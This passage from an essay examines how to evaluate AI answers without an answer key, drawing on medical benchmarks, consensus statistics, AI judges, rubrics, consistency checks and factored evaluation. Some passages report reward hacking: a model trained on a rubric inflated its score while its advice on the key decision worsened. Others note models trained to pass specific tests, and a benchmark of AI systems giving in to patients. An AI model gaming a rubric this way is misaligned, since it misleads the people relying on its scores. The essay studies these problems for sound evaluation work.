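The best models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study that tested four models, reached the same conclusion, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. In both versions, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it was built to reason at length before answering.

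The models tuned for reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often. That may well be overconfidence, which would be dangerous in a doctor. But panel scoring tends to give less credit for extreme answers, as the three-question example shows, so some of the gap could come from how the models used the scale. Gemini's 52.1% is about what a candidate would have earned on Lubarsky's three tests by answering 0 to every question, though Gemini answered a different set of questions.

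Other mistakes are unrelated to the scale. ICT&Health's *Study* (2025) reports that the models struggled with irrelevant facts, trying to explain why they mattered, whereas experienced doctors quickly dismiss them. An evaluator could separate these mistakes from scale-related ones by scoring the direction of each answer first and then its strength.

Later work has used similar questions with newer models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the public script concordance questions in a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has 194 cases written from the records of real emergency patients. At each stage of a case, the model is given a new finding and asked how it affects several competing diagnoses. Two emergency physicians answered every question independently and a third settled their disagreements, so this benchmark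 has a single answer key instead of partial credit. The scoring still treats a one-step difference from the key as less serious than a reversal.

The two physicians chose exactly the same point on the scale only 52.6% of the time. Their rankings of the diagnoses at the end of a case had a correlation of 0.77. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed ranking. The real gap is probably wider, because the agreed ranking removes some individual slips and is therefore easier to match than one physician's ranking. Extra reasoning again did not clearly help. The models did much better when Mehandru and colleagues gave them a physician's explanation of each finding, but the explanations may also have hinted at which diagnosis mattered.

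### Estimating a key that nobody has seen

Majority voting and panel scoring both treat panelists as equally reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each rater's reliability and the correct answers at the same time. Their example used anesthetists' judgments of whether patients were fit for surgery, with no record of the correct answers.

The method starts with a provisional key, such as the majority's answers, and uses it to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. One doctor, for example, might rarely miss a disease but often raise false alarms. The method then calculates a new key, giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable, and re-estimates their mistakes. It repeats these steps until the figures stop changing. It ends with a probability for every possible answer to every question and a set of error rates for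 every rater.

Cultural consensus theory does something similar with simpler mathematics. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published it in 1986 as a way to learn what a community believes, such as which illnesses it considers contagious, when the researcher doesn't know the answers. In their model, each person knows the answers to some share of the questions, called their *competence*, and guesses on the rest, with every option equally likely.

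Two people are certain to match when both know the answer. Any other matches are luck, which the theory subtracts. This leaves a simple rule:

chance-corrected agreement between A and B = competence of A × competence of B.

Suppose three doctors answer a long list of questions, and their chance-corrected agreements are 0.56 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.42 for B and C. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

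A² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64.

So A's competence is 0.8. B's is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and C's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. On yes-or-no questions, A knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, which makes A right 90% of the time. B is right 85% of the time and C 80%.

The evaluator can then use these estimates of the doctors' accuracy to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, still without looking anything up. Suppose B and C say yes to a question, A says no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The chance of this pattern is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.068 if the answer is yes, and 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.027 if it is no. The probability that "yes" is correct is therefore 0.068 / (0.068 + 0.027), or about 72%. If all three say yes, it is over 99%.

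Using agreement in place of an answer key depends on strong assumptions. Every question must have one correct answer that applies to all the raters, and the raters' errors must be independent. The raters must also be better than guessing as a group, because competences of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 would produce the same agreements as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

### Shared biases and rival schools

Suppose three doctors, A, B and C, are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, which gives each a competence of 0.6. A and B trained at the same hospital and make many of the same mistakes, while C trained elsewhere. C's chance-corrected agreement with each of the others is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A and B's is 0.81, because they often give the same wrong answer.

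| | True accuracy | Estimated competence | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A** | 80% | 0.9 | 95% |
| **Doctor B** | 80% | 0.9 | 95% |
| **Doctor C** | 80% | 0.4 | 70% |

The method counts the shared mistakes as evidence of skill and rates the only independent doctor the worst. When A and B give one answer and C gives the other, it estimates a 99% probability that A and B are right, but the true probability is about 55%.

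Detecting this problem takes more than three raters, because three raters have only three pairwise agreements, and calculating their competences uses all of them. Four raters have six agreements, two more than needed. If the assumptions hold, the agreement of A and B times that of C and D must equal the agreement of A and C times that of B and D. A large mismatch means that at least one assumption is wrong.

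The same kind of check can detect two schools of thought. Suppose ten raters are split evenly between two schools, and agreement is 0.64 within each school and 0.16 between schools. Researchers usually measure how much of the overall pattern of agreement a single shared key explains, and how much a second, separate pattern explains. Under a common rule of thumb, they accept the single key if the first figure is at least three times the second. Here the ratio is only 1.7, so the evaluator would know to estimate a separate key for each school.

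With eight raters in one school and two in the other, the ratio rises to 4.4 and the panel passes. The method gives the eight a competence of about 0.8 and the two a competence of about 0.25. The two may be just as expert as the eight, but their scores make them look as if they were mostly guessing. An evaluator who saw only these figures might drop them from the panel, and agreement among the remaining experts would be even higher.

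### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes most people make the same mistake and only a few know the right answer. In 2017 the economist Dražen Prelec, with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, proposed a way to find the minority's answer. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of people say yes, and that on average people predict 75% will say yes.

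| | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 65% | 75% | −10 points |
| **No** | 35% | 25% | +10 points |

"No" loses the vote, but it is the surprisingly popular answer and the correct one. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so they predict a lot of "yes" answers too. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on several kinds of question, including dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

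Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this method works on a single question and doesn't need a record of how each person usually performs. But it needs the people who are right to have some idea that they are in the minority. If the few who know about Harrisburg assumed that everyone else knew too, "no" would be less popular than predicted and the method could fail.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec published in 2004, uses the same two questions to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. One part of a person's score is the logarithm of the ratio of their answer's actual share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores ln(0.35 / 0.25) ≈ 0.34 and "yes" scores ln(0.65 / 0.75) ≈ −0.14. (The full method uses a geometric average of the predictions.) The other part rewards accurate predictions. Prelec proved that, in a large group and under certain assumptions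 about what people believe, answering honestly is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

Rewarding experts for answers that prove more common than predicted is useful when they might otherwise say what they think the organizer wants to hear. But on a contested question, a surprisingly popular answer shows only that people underestimated its support. For example, if 40% of psychiatrists think a chatbot needn't identify itself as an AI, and their colleagues expected 25%, the difference doesn't show that the 40% are right.

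### Checking AI judges without a key

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, asks how much an evaluator can learn about AI judges from their verdicts alone, without assuming that their errors are independent. Any disagreement between two judges shows that at least one of them made a mistake, but complete agreement could mean that both are always right or that both are always wrong.

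One example uses 25 comparisons of two chatbots' answers. The benchmark's creators preferred the first chatbot 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties.

Suppose an evaluator requires both judges to be right on at least 70% of the comparisons of each kind. GPT-4 chose the first chatbot only 4 times, so the first chatbot can have been truly better in at most 5 comparisons. If it had been better in 6, GPT-4 would have found at most 4 of them, or 67%. Similarly, the creators' 10 votes for the second chatbot allow at most 14 comparisons in which it was truly better, and GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4 true ties. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one judge must have missed the standard, whatever the right answers were.

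Corrada-Emmanuel's method can prove that at least one judge has failed, but not which one. It never flags judges who agree, so it would miss a bias that they all share and can't prove that a judge is reliable.

Some researchers have replaced the human panel with AI models. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests*, Hudon, Phan and colleagues had ChatGPT write a script concordance test for 25 medical students and used six AI "experts" to produce the answer key. The students averaged 22.8 out of 32. Hudon and colleagues conclude that AI models with access to the course materials can reliably simulate expert reasoning. One of their main pieces of evidence is that those models' answers had a correlation of 0.64 with the students', compared with 0.41 for models without the materials. But students who have just taken a course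 are likely to agree with a model given the course notes, even if neither reasons like an expert. The six "experts" were also only three AI products, each used twice, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

### AI judges tuned to a panel

A more common approach uses the human panel to train or adjust an AI judge, which can then grade far more answers than people could. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. Senior experts review AI answers and explain their reasoning in interviews. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, which other experts use to label a set of examples. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts' closely enough, without changing the standards to suit the judge.

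The first application was the news test described in the previous section. On examples held back from the tuning, the judge did well against the experts' final labels:

| | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge against the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of source** | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| **State-controlled source** | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| **Political neutrality** | 0.72 | 0.86 |
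| **Direction of political lean** | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so the judge's higher figures in three rows don't mean it was more consistent than the experts. About 62% of the answers in the neutrality test failed, so an F1 of 0.86 there corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.7, about the same as the agreement between the two experts.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two AI coding agents that had to invent their own standards for source quality. When identifying bad sources, the tuned judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. They conclude that prompting a capable model can't replace the experts' reasoning, but the comparison doesn't show this because the agents never saw the written standards or the experts' labels. The experts counted commercial, informal and state-controlled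 sources as bad, along with sources writing outside their field, so an agent with a different but sensible definition would have scored badly. A better test would give an untuned model the same written standards.

The tuned judge was also much weaker at judging whole answers. Its overall scores for the quality of an answer's sources correlated only 0.37 with the experts' scores. That was better than the agents' 0.14 and 0.16, but most users would care more about the overall score than about whether the judge labeled each source correctly.

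### A jury of AI models in a South African hospital

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of three AI models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on 300 real hospital cases. For each case, a panel of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis, then scored diagnoses made by AI models or ward doctors from 1 to 5 on four measures. The jury scored the same diagnoses. A second set of panels scored 30 of them again to show how much human experts differ.

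The jury was stricter than the specialists by about 1 point on average. Rouillard and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each jury score with the specialists' typical score for similar cases. This *calibration* never reverses the order of two scores. The table shows each group's agreement with the original panels, measured with a form of kappa that gives large differences more weight.

| | Second human panels | AI jury | AI jury after calibration |
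|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| **Other diagnoses considered** | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| **Reasoning** | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Patient safety** | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The calibrated jury agreed with the original panels more closely than other specialists did. But it had an advantage, because the calibration was meant to match those panels and the second panels' scores had no such adjustment. The human figures are also very uncertain because they come from only 30 diagnoses, and the 95% interval for the first row runs from 0.09 to 0.66.

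Comparing how each group ranked the diagnoses is fairer, because calibration hardly affects rankings. On all four measures, the jury's rankings of the same 30 diagnoses were closer to the original panels' rankings than the second panels' were. This is good evidence that the jury can apply a panel's view consistently. It is weaker evidence of the jury's own medical judgement, because the jury, like the second panels, received the original panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the truth.

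The jury seldom overlooked danger. Among diagnoses that the original panels considered risky, it rated only 4.2% as much safer, compared with 16.7% for the second panels, though the second panels' figure may be based on only a few cases. One of the jury's supposed errors was a mistake in the answer key, because the original panel had marked a diagnosis down for leaving out tuberculosis when tuberculosis was on the list.

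Using three models gave limited protection because they often failed on the same cases. At least one model made a serious safety error in 8 cases, and a majority did in 5 of those. The models' scores were strongly correlated, so adding a fourth similar model would probably not catch many more errors. Majority voting among AI judges can also remove a category of answer. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether AI models give in to patients' requests in simulated emergency care. Two clinicians labeled 5.3% and 10.5% of 95 conversations as "avoidance". The majority verdict of three AI judges was never "avoidance", although the judges agreed almost perfectly with the clinicians about when a model had given in.

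Rouillard and colleagues found a use for the jury that depends less on matching a panel's scores. They had it compare AI diagnoses with the ward doctors' diagnoses. The lower the safety score, the more often the specialists later rejected the ward doctor's diagnosis. A hospital could use such a jury to choose which cases its specialists review, and leave the final decision to them.

### What agreement with divided experts proves

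In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinical experts checked AI answers about cancer care, and pairs of them agreed 69% to 78% of the time, depending on what they were judging. An AI judge agreed with the experts about as often. This result is typical, and developers often take it to mean that the judge is as good as an expert.

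In cultural consensus theory, the chance-corrected agreement between two experts equals the product of their competences. Two experts who each have a competence of 0.6 therefore have an agreement of 0.36. An AI judge that also has an agreement of 0.36 with each of them has the same competence, while a judge with an agreement of 0.48 has a competence of 0.8 and is better than both. Even a perfect judge would reach an agreement of only 0.6, because the experts are often wrong. Low agreement with such experts therefore doesn't prove that a judge is bad, and agreement higher than the experts have with each other can be a sign that the judge is better than they are.

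This reasoning holds only if the judge's errors are independent of the experts', and tuning the judge on the experts' labels makes that unlikely. If the experts tend to overrate answers that sound confident, the judge will learn to do the same, which raises its agreement with them but lowers its accuracy. A judge that has learned to avoid the experts' mistakes will score lower for disagreeing with them. Warner and colleagues noticed this problem when they built their own AI judges, because some newer models could correct poor reference answers.

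When the experts disagree about values, the judge learns whichever view the panel's procedure selects. A judge tuned to match the psychiatrist who wanted chatbots to identify themselves as AI would fail many replies that another psychiatrist thought were fine. Goldfarb and colleagues send disputed cases to a larger group of experts and take a majority vote if that group can't agree. They acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might produce different labels, and they plan to mark ambiguous cases instead of giving each one a single label.

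Evaluators can check how much the judge's performance depends on the choice of panel by comparing its judgments with those of a second panel that took no part in the tuning. If the judge agrees with both panels about equally, it has probably learned standards that the profession shares, but if it agrees much more with the first, it has learned that panel's habits. This test can't detect a mistake that the whole profession makes.

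## How to judge advice on a risky decision

When a panel of eye surgeons votes on whether a patient should have an operation, the result depends on their medical knowledge and on how much each would mind a complication, but the patient needs only their knowledge. In Ought's example, someone who wears glasses asks whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the operation will save more money and time than it takes. The person doesn't know enough to choose between them.

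### Good decisions and good outcomes

*Decision quality* means how good a choice was given what people could know when they made it. A good choice can turn out badly, so an evaluator can't reliably judge the advice by how the operation turns out. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious, lasting complication. (This figure and the other numbers about eye surgery are invented.) An evaluator who judged by results would conclude that advice to have surgery was right 98% of the time, even if the patients dreaded complications so much that they should have refused.

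People often judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

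The students saw both versions of each case, and many repeated their first answer from memory, which probably made the effect look smaller. Another experiment avoided this problem. Each of 111 students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them, with a prize for red. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, which was half red, or a mystery deck with an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests the mystery deck has fewer red cards. Yet the students were more willing to let the classmate choose for them again after two wins, and less willing after two losses.

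*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and found the effect again. Doctors show it too, though senior doctors show it less. An evaluator can prevent it by having graders judge the advice before they learn what happened.

Outcomes are still useful in two situations. If a grader doesn't know what the adviser knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Results from many similar patients can also show that the adviser's estimate of a risk was wrong. If 60 of 1,000 patients have complications when the adviser predicted 20, bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

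Outcomes can also affect an answer key without anyone noticing. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of an insurer that sorts claims into routine ones and ones that need a specialist. If a claim treated as routine never becomes expensive, the insurer may record that choice as correct, even if it was a poor decision that turned out well by luck.

### The same facts, two right answers

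The usual way to compare risky options is by *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Count keeping the glasses as 0 and successful surgery as a benefit of 1. Let *k* be how many times worse a serious complication would be than the benefit is good. Then

expected value of surgery = 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × *k*.

This is above zero when *k* is less than 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. Two patients with identical eyes might give different values for *k*:

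| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm of a complication, compared with the benefit** | 30 times | 80 times |
| **Expected benefit** | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Expected harm** | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| **Expected value of surgery** | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| **Highest risk worth taking** | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Patients A and B both understand the medicine correctly, but A should have the eye surgery and B should keep wearing glasses because their circumstances differ. For example, A might be a keen swimmer who hates contact lenses, and B might be an illustrator whose income depends on sharp sight.

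The last row also shows that an accurate risk estimate matters more to some patients than to others. If the true risk could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, A should have surgery regardless, while B's best choice depends on the exact figure.

An answer key with the same answer for every patient would therefore reward the wrong advisers. Suppose half of 100 patients are like A and half are like B, and "yes" is the correct answer in the key for all of them because most surgeons would have the operation. An adviser who always says yes scores 100%, while one who asks what each patient cares about and advises each one correctly scores 50%.

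The evaluator can still check a good deal:

| What to check | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | Most people who have surgery will still need reading glasses in middle age | Medical references |
| **Probabilities** | A serious complication has a 2% chance | Results from similar patients |
| **Omitted considerations** | The patient already has dry eyes, or could wait a few years | A list compiled by several experts |
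| **Fit with the person's values** | The advice uses the patient's view of the harm, not the adviser's | Ask the patient |
| **Whether the conclusion follows** | At 30 times the benefit, a 2% risk favors surgery | Redo the reasoning |

### Rubrics for moral dilemmas

A rubric turns checks like these into points. *MoReBench* (2025) has rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas, from whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might require an answer to identify who would be affected, explain how it weighs competing considerations, or avoid recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

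The criteria mostly concern the reasoning rather than the verdict. To check that they didn't favor one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a bias of up to about 0.1, but the result is good evidence that arguments for opposite conclusions can get similar marks under a well-designed rubric.

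Experts also agreed fairly well on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.75. They agreed much more than the psychiatrists did when rating chatbot replies overall, probably because it is easier to judge whether an answer mentions a particular person's interests than how good the answer is.

The 2025 models tested on *MoReBench* avoided harmful advice about four-fifths of the time, but met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations logically. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the criteria were partly responsible for the low scores. *MoReBench*'s experts were told to include only points that most good answers would make, regardless of their line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 public criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and a second model reviewed the changes. With the revised criteria, the average score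 of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

It is hard to tell whether rewriting the criteria made the test fairer or just easier. Afterwards, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the new criteria hardly separate strong models from weak ones. As Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody has given people the same task, so even a score of 60% could be below, at or above human level.

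Zhu and Lazar's other experiment is more useful for finding omitted considerations. They asked AI models to write rubrics instead of answers. The rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the philosophers' rubrics and included many points the philosophers had left out. Some of these were general advice about how to reason, which not everyone would count as a moral consideration. But an evaluator could ask a model to suggest criteria for judging advice about eye surgery and have experts decide which ones matter.

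### HealthBench and the physicians' own answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health questions, includes a human comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and roughly 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria each reply meets. A reply's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the most it could have earned.

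Borgohain and Mariathas report that two physicians judging the same criterion agreed 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. Yet physicians disagreed in only 22.5% of cases. The agreement figures are probably lower than this implies because they give "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, although 77% of all verdicts were "met". Physicians disagreed most about whether a reply had sought enough context, in 30% of cases, and least about whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty, in 19%. The disagreement about context is a problem for advice on surgery, because whether to ask the patient another question is one of an adviser's most important decisions.

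In OpenAI's first tests, answers that physicians wrote without AI help scored lowest. Physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 on their own were outscoring physicians.

OpenAI's later and harder HealthBench Professional gave physicians unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores, all for models that newer ones have since overtaken:

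| | Score |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians** | 59.0 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 48.1 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 47.0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 43.8 |
| **Physicians** | 43.7 |
| **Grok 4.2** | 36.1 |

About a third of the conversations came from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. This makes the models' lead over physicians more convincing, although OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

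The result shows that these models' replies meet more of the criteria physicians consider important. It is weaker evidence that the models give better advice. OpenAI itself notes, about the original test, that doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages. A doctor who mentions only the two most important points and plans to discuss the others in person loses marks for leaving them out.

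An average score can also hide a few dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average, and that emergencies were among their weak points.

### How an answer can score well and miss the point

Most rubrics add up points, so an answer can make up for a serious omission with minor extras. Suppose a rubric for advice on eye surgery gives 10 points for asking how the patient feels about complications and 2 points for each of ten smaller matters, such as mentioning eye drops. An answer that includes the question and two of the smaller matters gets 14 of 30 points, while one that omits the question but covers all ten smaller matters gets 20.

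*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this problem by editing answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the average score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording the answer could change it.

The researchers then trained a small language model to maximize its rubric score. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to check whether a reply gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to seek care.

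Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the lost score, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the points were combined helped more. The researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer met all of them and avoided a specified serious mistake. A model trained this way scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the main decision. The second score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The same AI model judged both sets of criteria, but when it and a model from another company compared the medical answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's.

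A rubric can also miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in otherwise unchanged medical answers, such as a dose a hundred times too high. The rubric scores often stayed the same, even though clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors said in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

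Rubric criteria catch more errors when they state a specific fact. When Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from a detailed rubric, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs of correct and incorrect answers rose from 4% to 39%. A rubric for eye surgery should therefore say "gives the risk of a serious complication as about 2%" rather than "mentions the risk". It also needs a separate check for false statements, since no one can list every possible mistake.

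### Consistency tests

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer to any one question may still know how the answers to several questions should relate to each other. If an adviser recommends surgery to a patient when the surgery carries a 2% risk, it should also recommend it to the same patient when the risk is 1%. If it doesn't, at least one of the two recommendations is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

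*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies consistency checks to chess, forecasting and law. The chess program it tests plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and allows no castling doesn't affect who should win, but in about 180 of 200,000 such positions, it changed the program's evaluation by more than a quarter of its full range.

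For forecasting, they checked whether GPT-4's answers obeyed four rules. The table shows how often it broke each one by a wide margin:

| Rule | GPT-4's serious violations |
|---|---|
| **The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%** | 10.9% |
| **Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast** | 12.5% |
| **Running totals never fall, and sports records never get worse** | 16.0% |
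| **Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule** | 58.8% |

The chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens. It also equals the chance of B times the chance of A if B happens. Bayes' rule is the equality of these two products.

In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether defendants should get bail. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, it refused bail but would have granted it if their criminal record had been worse.

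These models are now very old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, and "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, extended it. They measured inconsistency by how much money someone could make by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores.

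An evaluator could run several such tests on advice about eye surgery. The advice should stay the same if the question describes a 98% chance of success instead of a 2% chance of a complication. It shouldn't change from no to yes when a patient says a complication would be worse than they first thought. Baron and Hershey's experiment also makes a good test for graders, including AI judges. The evaluator shows them the same advice twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, and checks whether the mark changes.

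The main objection is that an adviser can be coherent and wrong. Suppose an adviser believes that the risk of a serious complication is 20% when it is really 2%. It would tell patients A and B to keep their glasses however they phrased the question, and its reasoning would be flawless. An adviser that always says no would also pass these tests. In forecasting, a model that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies three of the four rules above even if it has no information about the events. Fluri and colleagues accept that passing their tests doesn't show that a model deserves trust.

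Developers can also train a model to pass particular tests. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations when questions were reworded rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests secret and check the facts as well.

### Breaking a judgement into questions a layperson can check

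Ought proposed *factored evaluation* as another way for people to judge answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. A judge who can't decide between two answers asks simpler questions, and keeps breaking those down until each is easy to check.

To choose between the two experts on eye surgery, the judge might first ask which factors matter. Two more experts could give different lists, one naming appearance, cost and complications, and the other naming fraud and cancer. The judge may not know which list is better, but could ask which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and which appear in the latest clinical trial. Anyone can check the answer about Reddit by reading the posts. The judge then asks how surgery and glasses compare on each factor in the better list, and finally which choice those comparisons support.

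In Ought's early experiments, the judge had to assess claims about a text that only the experts had read. One text was about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, and the judge had to decide whether the plan could have worked. Questions like this have right answers, so Ought could check whether the judge had chosen correctly.

Ought reported mixed results in "Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time" (2020). Staff wrote short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some bad arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

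If an argument has five sound steps and one person judges each step with 90% accuracy, all five steps pass only 59% of the time. If three people vote on each step and the majority decides, all five pass 87% of the time, provided that their mistakes are independent. Extra votes help less when people disagree because of an unclear question.

Critics also object that some judgements can't be broken into parts. Slightly dry eyes and a job in an air-conditioned office may each be a minor concern, but together they could be a good reason for a patient to avoid surgery. A judge who considers each factor separately would miss this. A surgeon may also see from a scan that something is wrong without being able to explain it step by step.

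Ought's proposal partly answers the first problem, because the judge can ask whether any factors make each other worse, though a layperson has to know to ask this. The second problem is more serious, and the judge may have to rely on the surgeon's record with similar scans.

The hardest judgement to break into parts is how bad a complication would be. A patient could consider pain, lost work and worry separately, but adding them up might not capture what living with all three would be like. The patient is the right person to make this judgement, so nobody needs to check it against an expert's. Factored evaluation can still help by separating it from the medical questions, so that an adviser can't present their own attitude to risk as a medical fact.

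### Is expected utility the right standard?

The comparison of patients A and B assumed that a rational person chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Helzner uses this rule as an example of a stated standard for checking an AI system's choices, but notes that people dispute it.

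The best-known argument for maximizing expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions will choose as if doing so. The most disputed condition is *independence*. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, whatever the other outcome is, as long as it is the same in both gambles.

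In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate this condition:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice 1** | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| **Choice 2** | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain $1 million in choice 1 and the chance of $5 million in choice 2. No set of utilities is consistent with both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means 11% of the utility of $1 million is more than 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second means it is less.

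Defenders of expected utility say that these people are making a mistake. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that they may not be. A rational person can care about how an option's possible results are spread out, including how bad the worst one is, as well as about their average. For an option with two possible results, her theory gives

value = worst result + *r*(*p*) × (best result − worst result),

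where *p* is the probability of the best result and *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is the same as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person gives the worst result extra weight.

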